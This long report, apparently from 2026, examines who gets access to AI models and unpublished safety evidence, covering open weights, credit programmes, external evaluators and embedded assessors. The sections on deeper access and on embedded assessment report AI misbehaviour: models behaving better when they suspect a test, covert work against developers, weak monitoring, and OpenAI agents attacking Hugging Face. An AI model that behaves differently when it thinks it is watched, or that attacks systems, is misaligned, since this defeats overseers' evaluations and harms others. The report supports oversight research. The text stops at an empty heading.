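Google used automatic approval for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025. Users got the files immediately after accepting the terms. Nobody decided on their requests, so this was not really access on request, despite the request form. A gatekeeper can treat applicants differently only when approval is manual.

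Researchers can download many open-weight models without requesting access. As of July 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had made the weights of their frontier models public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), which compared seven companies. Google and xAI had published only non-frontier models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The UK institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at carrying out cyberattacks.

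For many projects, an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is good enough. Researchers also tend to study models they can download. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that used or studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. But researchers who want to know whether a particular closed model is safe cannot substitute an open-weight one.

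### Refusals by country and affiliation

Some refusals follow from official rules. In 2024, Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the European Union or to companies based there. A researcher in Paris therefore could not lawfully download them for any project. In 2025, Meta told applicants for Llama 4 to give their full legal name and their organisation's full name without acronyms, and warned that those who didn't might be unable to get the model. It may have wanted these details to check applicants against sanctions lists.

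Other refusals are known only from the people who were refused. On Hugging Face's discussion pages, many users have complained that Meta rejected their request for a Llama model without giving a reason. Some were in China and suspected that was why. These reports are weak evidence of unequal treatment, because people who got the files had no reason to post, and someone rejected for a mistyped name would see the same message as someone rejected for their nationality. The complaints do show that Meta sometimes decided without giving reasons or offering an appeal, which is informal gatekeeping even when applicants must first fill in a form.

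This kind of refusal hinders a researcher less than a professor's failure to reply, because other users often repost the weights for download without a form, while a dataset may exist only on the professor's laptop.

### Between an API and a copy

Short of handing over a copy, a developer can offer several forms of grey-box and white-box access, each suited to different research.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Research it permits |
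|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to choose each possible next word | Measuring behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary tests |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Finding abilities that the model's safety training hides |
| Reading internal activations | Record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Looking for signs that the model has recognised a test |
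| Changing internal activations | Strengthen or suppress part of the computation | Testing which internal states cause a behaviour |
| On-site work | Examine the model at the developer's premises, without taking the weights away | Studies too sensitive for a remote connection |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, without the developer's involvement | Studies that the developer cannot observe or stop |

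Output probabilities greatly reduce the testing researchers need to do. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who sees only the answers must ask it about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. With access to the probabilities, the researcher can read that rate directly after asking once.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out which levels of model access the research required. In 2023, much of the research on what models could do only required querying them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often required both reading and changing them. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

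Questions and answers have since become less informative, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers edited the reasoning that o3 wrote before acting. When they removed passages where it speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only read o3's answers could not have run this experiment and might have thought the model better behaved than it was.

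A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in 0.8%. Techniques for reading activations can give wrong results, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's finding without access to the activations. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should normally get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used. Testing models is Apollo's work, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its examples support the argument.

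Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone with full access to activations and training signals might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. They think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

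*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggests another option. Instead of sharing the weights, a company could run researchers' code on its private model and return the results. Researchers can already run experiments remotely on the internals of large open-weight models, so the basic technique exists. The company would still have to inspect the code and make sure that the results didn't reveal the weights.

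### Who has had deeper access

Developers have opened some of these levels to the public and granted others case by case. OpenAI, for instance, had a public fine-tuning service in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, the same access as an employee. Anthropic also tested a service that let interested outside developers adjust some of Claude's internal features. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reports that they were to share their projects and give feedback in return.

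Even well-known evaluators have often had less access. Outside evaluators got at most black-box access to a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The procedure can be very informal. In *Model access for third parties*, an online discussion from mid-2026, one participant recalled that OpenAI had freely given outsiders API access to the base version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Outsiders could have got it by sending a Slack message. This is one person's memory, and the same participant thought few outsiders wanted the base model. But a researcher can only send that message if they know whom to write to and share a Slack workspace with that person.

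Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research APIs, with features such as fine-tuning and output probabilities, at least for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". Even if a technical solution resolved the security problem, the developer would still decide which researchers and projects qualify.

### Copies and lesser access

Requests for model weights resemble requests for datasets in that the requester wants a copy and the holder loses control of the files after sending them. Meta's application forms for OPT-175B and LLaMA were therefore the closest equivalents in AI to sharing data on request. An audit study of these forms might have worked, but no one appears to have published one while they were in use. Today's manually approved downloads are similar, except that a rejected applicant can often find the same files elsewhere.

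For the weights of leading closed models, there is hardly any difference in how requests are treated. If a developer refuses everyone who asks, the grant rate is zero for both James Whitfield and Kabelo Molefe. A few recipients may still get the weights through partnerships like the one at Los Alamos, but those depend on relations between companies and governments, and an experiment with emails from students reveals little about them.

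The experiments with names and universities are more relevant to lower levels of access, which developers grant to some people and refuse to others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that scientists pay more attention to affiliation when sharing is riskier. If so, a developer that lets a stranger fine-tune a model on its own servers, and can end that access, has less reason to rely on affiliation than a professor who sends out sensitive data.

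## Does it matter who you are when you apply to an AI company for access?

AI companies ask applicants where they work, even when the access on offer is easy to withdraw. Researchers without the right affiliation, or in the wrong country, often cannot apply. It is harder to tell whether companies also prefer some eligible applicants to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly announced totals, such as the number of applications or awards, which don't show who succeeded.

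### Credits for studying AI models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, described earlier, gives up to $1,000 in credits to affiliated researchers and research nonprofits. Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, reports that the programme gives priority to early-stage researchers, especially those with little money or institutional support. If OpenAI's reviewers follow this policy, a student at a poorly funded university should have a better chance than an equally good student at a rich one. In the 2026 dataset experiment, by contrast, students at lower-ranked universities did slightly worse. Favouring the less privileged student is also unequal treatment, although many people would welcome it. The policy doesn't help independent researchers, who have no institution to name on the form.

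Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives outside researchers free API credits for work on AI safety. Anthropic awards the credits for a particular project, and researchers who want to continue must reapply, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which summarised both programmes' published terms as of December 2025. Recipients must follow Anthropic's usage policy. When Lavinda examined the programme in September 2026, its public terms didn't state how long the credits last. Neither study looked at what Anthropic tells the people it rejects.

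According to the same summary, neither company had disclosed what recipients of its credits may publish. A researcher who finds something embarrassing about Claude may therefore wonder how it will affect their next application. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid such findings, even if nobody censors them. It doesn't document any case of a company refusing to renew credits because of such findings.

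### Free subscriptions for scientists

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is far larger, but it helps scientists use AI in their own research, for instance to model proteins or review the literature, whereas the two credit programmes support research on AI. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026) and changed most of the terms in November.

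| | First round, summer 2026 | Second round, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size of the programme | 100,000 researchers | Up to 200,000 researchers |
| What recipients get | A year of access similar to ChatGPT Pro | Up to a year of ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription |
| Seats per award | The applicant and up to four colleagues at the same institution | The applicant and up to two collaborators at any eligible academic institution |
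| Institutions | Accredited, degree-granting universities that do a lot of research | "Eligible" academic institutions in supported countries |
| How OpenAI chooses | By lottery among eligible applicants | First come, first served |

In the first round, applicants had to verify their affiliation and describe their research and what they wanted to use AI for. More than 13,000 applied, and on 10 August OpenAI announced a lottery for the first 10,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waiting list. For the second round, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 awards of three seats each, enough for 150,000 people.

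A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, so reviewers cannot favour anyone once eligibility is settled. First come, first served also leaves little room for favouritism, but it rewards speed. Someone who hears about the programme a week late, or is teaching or asleep when applications open, may miss out. Researchers on the waiting list had an advantage, because OpenAI promised to email the qualifying ones before opening applications to everyone else on 23 November.

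Indian researchers may also have had a three-day head start. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* (2026) gives 20 November as the opening date for them. The newspaper may have got the date wrong, but when places are first come, first served, three days could decide who gets one.

Only faculty members and postdoctoral researchers can apply in the second round, so the PhD students in the dataset experiments would not have qualified, whether named James Whitfield or Kabelo Molefe. A professor might have been able to give one of them a spare seat, though. The eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics and physics, which leaves out a political scientist who studies how chatbots influence voters. OpenAI tells approved applicants to expect an email with a workspace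 link, but its help page has no information on whether or how it notifies the others.

Researchers at a few institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, had access before applications opened. The Institute for Advanced Study grants no degrees, so it would not have met the published requirement. OpenAI presumably approached it directly or agreed to an exception, but an equally strong institute elsewhere had no published way to ask for the same treatment.

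The subscriptions were also worth more than the credits offered for studying AI. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) puts the price of a comparable Pro account at $200 a month. If all five members of a team got Pro-level access, a first-round award was worth about $12,000 over the year, or 12 times the largest grant from the Researcher Access Program. A computer scientist who studies AI safety can apply for both, but a safety researcher at a small nonprofit can apply only for the credits.

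Anthropic has similar schemes for scientists. Its AI for Science programme has given free credits to researchers since May 2025, and a separate plan offers research groups discounted seats. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups around the world. If a partner distributes credits itself, it also decides who gets them, and researchers with links to it have a route that others lack.

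### Entry rules and unused awards

Lavinda expected programmes like these to have hidden obstacles. In *After the Award*, Lavinda started with 15 programmes and kept the ten that met three conditions on 19 September 2026: they offered AI models or computing power for AI to academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms openly, and were taking applications or planned to. Anthropic ran four of the ten and OpenAI two. The others were a US government computing scheme and three programmes run by Stanford, the University of Toronto and a consortium in Connecticut.

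Lavinda then coded ten features of each programme from saved copies of its public pages. Lavinda did this twice, with help from AI models, and kept the two sets of results separate.

| Programmes, out of ten | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Don't state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Report nothing about use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Don't state who is liable for how the team uses the access | 5 | 7 |
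| Don't clearly let the recipient start the intended work without the institution's involvement | 8 | 9 |

The last row includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear, so it doesn't mean that eight or nine programmes have such a barrier.

The two passes often disagreed when a feature required interpretation. One counted 54 eligibility conditions across the ten programmes and the other counted 37, largely because a long application form can count as one condition or several. But they agreed on every programme's restrictions on the type of institution, which is the feature that matters most for who gets in. If both passes relied on similar AI models, they may have made the same mistakes.

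In each pass, Lavinda found only three hidden obstacles, cases in which a programme required something that it didn't list as a condition and that the researcher couldn't do alone. Most of the problems arose after the award. Lavinda calls the gap between receiving access and getting the institution's permission to use it for the intended research the "authorization gap".

The example is the workspace that the university had neither approved nor refused after 18 days, which is about 5% of the access period for a one-year award. Lavinda had asked to use it with supervised students, and only for public or otherwise unrestricted information. Under the university's policy, its vendor management office would route such requests, but the policy didn't specify who would decide them or how long it would take. The university had still not replied when Lavinda published the paper.

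A single case in which the researcher was also the applicant shows that this can happen, but not how often. It plausibly happens more at institutions without dedicated staff to review AI tools, so two researchers may get quite different amounts of use from identical awards. Institutions can do better without approving everything. Lavinda points to the University of Maryland, which publishes the ways its staff can get Claude and notes where it offers no central support.

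A programme that counts only its awards would miss the problem. Lavinda therefore proposes that programmes record the share of awards that are used, how long recipients take to start, and whether they are still using the access after, say, 90 days. Programmes should also ask whether the institution has given permission, and state who is responsible for the people a recipient adds.

### Who gets to run the tests

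Researchers who obtain access may still have little control over what they test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. It looked at who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, models, data and money needed to run it.

In four of the projects, institutions outside Africa controlled the resources and most or all of the design. In one of these, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all the training and analysis in Spain. The African clinicians became co-authors for collecting the images. In five other projects, African researchers designed the work but controlled none of the resources needed to run or continue an evaluation. Two of these five were critiques or reviews that didn't involve running models. In the remaining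 three projects, African teams controlled the design and at least some of the resources. One of these teams, Sunbird AI in Uganda, paid for its computing with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation.

Several of the African-led projects received help from AI companies. Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI, and so did AfroBench, which covers 64 languages. IrokoBench combined support from five short-term sources, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. So OpenAI doesn't refuse all African-led projects. But we can't tell from the twelve cases how often it accepts them, because teams that were turned down for credits and gave up would have had no project to include.

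The study rates only two of the projects as highly independent, Sunbird's and one by South African universities that used mostly their own computers. Projects with African design but without control of the resources were rated partially independent at most. This is partly because of how the researchers defined the terms. They treated a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. The distinction is reasonable, but a team that depends on a charity also has to ask for more money when the grant ends.

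The study also covers three joint tests that a network of government AI institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. Most of the members come from rich countries, so these tests can show whether the pattern is limited to Africa.

| Recorded role in the joint tests | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Helped lead all three tests and ran models in each | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Helped lead one test and ran models in it | Japan, United States |
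| Led none, but ran models in two | Australia |
| Led none, but ran models in one | EU AI Office, France, South Korea |
| Led none, with no record of running models | Canada, Kenya |

Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instructions. Canada didn't run any models either, so national income alone doesn't explain the division of work. The published reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models.

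Refusals by AI companies can't explain it either, at least in the language tests. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in the first exercise, and Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the second. All three are open-weight models, so Kenya could have run them without a developer's help if it had enough computing power and staff. The joint tests therefore provide some evidence about how governments divide their work, but very little about how companies treat applicants.

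The researchers see another drawback to this arrangement. In the third test, automated scoring disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. But in the second test, disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead that test, so having a say in the design evidently doesn't guarantee good scoring in one's own language.

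### Rejections without an answer

The complaint that AI companies don't tell applicants they have been rejected dates from the early days of researcher access programmes. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that these programmes "often" failed to notify rejected applicants. They cited 2023 work by Bommasani and colleagues for this and didn't survey applicants themselves. They also reported a related complaint, from discussions with their own colleagues, that researchers without connections might hear nothing.

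Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions were skewed, because they left out people who had never started safety research, perhaps for lack of access. People who had given up might have described worse experiences, but those who had received access without trouble had less reason to bring it up. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that some of the silence was innocent, because the companies had too many applications and too few people to read them.

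The paper compared the policies of seven AI companies, four of which had some kind of researcher programme: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere. Many of its authors worked at MIT, Stanford or Princeton. If researchers at such universities found the programmes hard to get into, a prestigious affiliation may help less than knowing someone at the company.

Since then, OpenAI has promised applicants to its Researcher Access Program a decision by email. It also announced how it would choose the first participants in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, and told those who lost the lottery that they remained eligible for later rounds. Those applicants at least know why they weren't chosen, but applicants whom OpenAI considers ineligible, or whose safety proposals it doesn't find relevant enough, still have no published right to an explanation.

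### What the published totals reveal

An audit study, in which researchers send matched applications from different kinds of applicants, would provide direct evidence of unequal treatment. Success rates by country, institution or background would at least show where to look for it. Lavinda, Longpre and colleagues, and the study of African evaluators provide neither, because they examined programme terms, researchers' experiences and completed projects.

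OpenAI estimated that its first 13,000 lottery applications represented up to 65,000 seats, or five each. If all the applicants were eligible and every winner used all five seats, there were enough seats for 2,000 applications to win, an overall success rate of roughly 15%. The rate among eligible applicants would have been higher if OpenAI had disqualified some applicants or if winners had taken fewer seats.

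This estimate doesn't reveal any bias, but the lottery would make bias easier to find. Random selection cannot systematically favour one country over another, so any large difference in success rates would have to come from the eligibility check. To detect bias there, outsiders would need to know how many applicants from each country passed.

OpenAI has published a world map of waiting-list signups, based on the estimated country of each person's institution. Signups show where the demand is. A country with few signups may have few scientists, or many who already pay for ChatGPT. Its researchers may also not have heard of the programme, or may expect to be rejected. A country with many signups may still get few awards.

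Anthropic's announcement that it has supported "hundreds of projects" has the opposite limitation, because it counts successes but not applications. Research on people who were given access has the same limitation. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, and compared seven fields and three age groups. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it. Their study can show how participants use ChatGPT, but not whether OpenAI turned away people who would have used it just as well.

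OpenAI could publish more without identifying anyone. Its terms already allow it to combine application data with public information for research, as long as it reports only aggregate results.

### Rules about countries and affiliations

Published entry rules are the strongest evidence that it matters who applies. Suppose two researchers send OpenAI the same proposal, but only one works in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI accepts only that researcher's application for review. This is unequal treatment by the definition used for the dataset experiments, because the two requests differ only in where the sender works. It differs from a professor ignoring an email because of the sender's name, since OpenAI does it openly and may have legal reasons for it.

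Affiliation rules are harder to classify because they deliberately treat independent researchers differently from university employees. They can also affect nationalities or ethnic groups unequally, but only indirectly, as in the earlier example of countries A and B. The size of this effect depends on who would apply without the rules, and none of the programmes' published totals show that.

The first-round requirement that a university do a lot of research probably had a larger effect than a simple affiliation rule would have. It excluded teaching colleges and smaller universities, whose researchers are also less likely to have money for a subscription. This is a poor way to find the people who would gain most from free access, though a company may want to reach those who publish most. The second-round help page omits that wording and requires an "eligible" institution, without defining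 the term. OpenAI may have admitted more universities or just moved the details elsewhere.

Lavinda found that half of the ten programmes accept only certain types of institution, so such rules are common, but not necessarily unfair. For example, a state computing scheme for universities has an obvious reason to exclude companies. To estimate how unequal the rules' effect is, we would need to know which groups each rule excludes and how many good proposals those groups would have sent.

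### Where the successful researchers are

Geographic patterns are weaker evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues in which people from the Global South were under-represented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. Companies may have rejected them more often, but many may never have applied because they lacked computing power. The paper also cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. The pattern alone doesn't show that companies treat applicants unequally or that their rules affect applicants unequally.

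There is better evidence that equal awards can have unequal effects. The same paper cites Solatorio and colleagues, who found that the same useful output from a language model costs more in languages with little training data. Companies charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text, and their models tend to split text in these languages into more tokens. If a test in Kiswahili takes one and a half times as many tokens as the same test in English, $1,000 in credits pays for two-thirds as many tests. A researcher in Nairobi who tests the model in Kiswahili therefore gets less from the award than one in London who tests it in English, even though reviewers treated them the same.

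### Knowing someone at the company

Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" among researchers that access to OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programmes. Some other evidence fits this. OpenAI gave free credits to the Uhura benchmark project, which had several OpenAI employees as co-authors, and people could reportedly get the base version of GPT-4 if they knew whom to message on Slack.

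An employee might persuade a reviewer to approve a friend's proposal over an equally good one from a stranger, which would be unequal treatment. An employee might also tell the friend about the programme early, or explain which topics the company cares about. The friend could then apply sooner or write a better proposal, and even reviewers who didn't know about the friendship would approve it more often, which would be an unequal effect. Personal ties may also make no difference, and people who work on what OpenAI considers important may tend both to know its staff and to write relevant proposals.

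OpenAI staff may have obtained the credits for their colleagues on Uhura, or the project may have deserved them anyway, since few tests existed for these languages. One project cannot show which explanation is right, because there is no similar project without friends at OpenAI to compare it with. Personal ties are still the most plausible source of hidden unequal treatment in these programmes, since the researchers who complained about them described how decisions seemed to be made, not just who got access.

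Longpre and colleagues also worry that companies may favour researchers who share their values. A safety researcher at a famous university who has publicly criticised OpenAI might then be less likely to get access than an unknown researcher who hasn't. Comparing success rates by country or university would not reveal this bias, nor would an audit study that varied only names and affiliations.

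## Who gets to see unpublished safety evaluations?

AI companies show a few outside organisations the evidence behind their safety claims. Everyone else depends on what the companies and those organisations publish. Researchers can apply for credits or subscriptions, but the evaluators with the most access usually get it by invitation from the companies.

### What a public safety report leaves out

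Anthropic publishes its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and keeps a fuller version inside the company. The public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic defends eight claims in that section, including that it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and includes Claude's review of the argument. An appendix explains how the company monitors its internal use of the models.

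METR, a nonprofit, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

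The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore have followed the whole argument and still trusted the monitoring too much. The examples changed METR's view of one safeguard but not its overall verdict.

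METR relied entirely on Anthropic's document for this review and could do little to check it. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the result or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding evidence. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

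How well this works depends on how much the evaluators can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they concealed.

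According to METR, much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Who examines the evidence matters more when it is ambiguous, because another competent evaluator might reach a different conclusion and readers cannot check which is right.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. For this review, METR saw a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data.

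### How OpenAI chose testers before 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work since the launch of GPT-4:

- Independent laboratories tested models with their own methods, often before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity could try the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its unedited reasoning.
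- Methodology reviewers examined OpenAI's tests without repeating them. Before releasing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the computing power to do the same, so reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.
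- Subject experts tried realistic tasks from their own field and judged how much the model would help a novice.

OpenAI called its assessors "trusted" and "qualified", and wrote that good evaluation takes specialised expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods. It did not explain how an organisation could show that it met these requirements, or how it could ask to become an assessor. This was informal gatekeeping, even if OpenAI chose well. The emphasis on stable funding also favours established groups, although a company can reduce this advantage by paying assessors for their work.

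OpenAI repeatedly named several of the same testers. In an answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers of o3, alongside the US and British government institutes. A few months later, OpenAI cited published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular in its account of external testing.

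OpenAI's assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, the terms of the agreement were themselves confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Results from unreleased models were also confidential. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, whatever they found, and some declined payment.

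In early 2026, METR tried a wider assessment that looked at whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which unpublished information METR could include in the public report.

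### Promises of employee-like access

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreed scope of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons for working this way. A model may do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before anyone tests the release version. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings, and evaluators can learn neither by testing the model alone.

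This argument became more urgent after OpenAI's AI agents recently attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

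Ten days later, OpenAI published a narrower plan, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Several assessors would examine different parts of OpenAI's safety cases, according to their expertise. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it had missed, but they would still start from an argument the company had written. OpenAI would have time to fix any problems before the assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

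That same week, researchers at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, and their co-authors published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. They wanted companies to start with three areas: monitoring of AI agents used in-house, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. They also argued that embedding evaluators could give them more access while keeping the material more secure.

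### METR inside Anthropic

By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving METR this kind of access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

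METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

These terms seem to restrict Anthropic more than the terms of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information. METR may have agreed to that assessment before the new terms applied. Its later publications will show whether the narrower categories let readers see more of the evidence.

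Besides METR, Anthropic is working on evaluations with SecureBio, whose tests include one of what models know about virology, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes what OpenAI and the assessors announced about each organisation's work.

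| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Who will read the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that used reinforcement learning, with a second study of its monitoring planned | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
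| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | The public, after OpenAI's redactions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

Apollo Research's pilot is the longer of the two whose lengths have been published. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards the behaviour they are worried about, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would detect it.

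Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. If no document supports an employee's warning, the public may therefore learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

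OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. The contract excerpts from 2025 allowed much less and made the terms of the agreement confidential.

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff are to spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and selected test materials, and use some of their own tools. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives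 and the board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, but it cannot publish any results about the internal-only models. If Apollo is right that serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, the public will not see some of the findings that embedding is best suited to produce.

To limit conflicts of interest, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI's protocols for the whole programme also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

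### Complaints about the pilots

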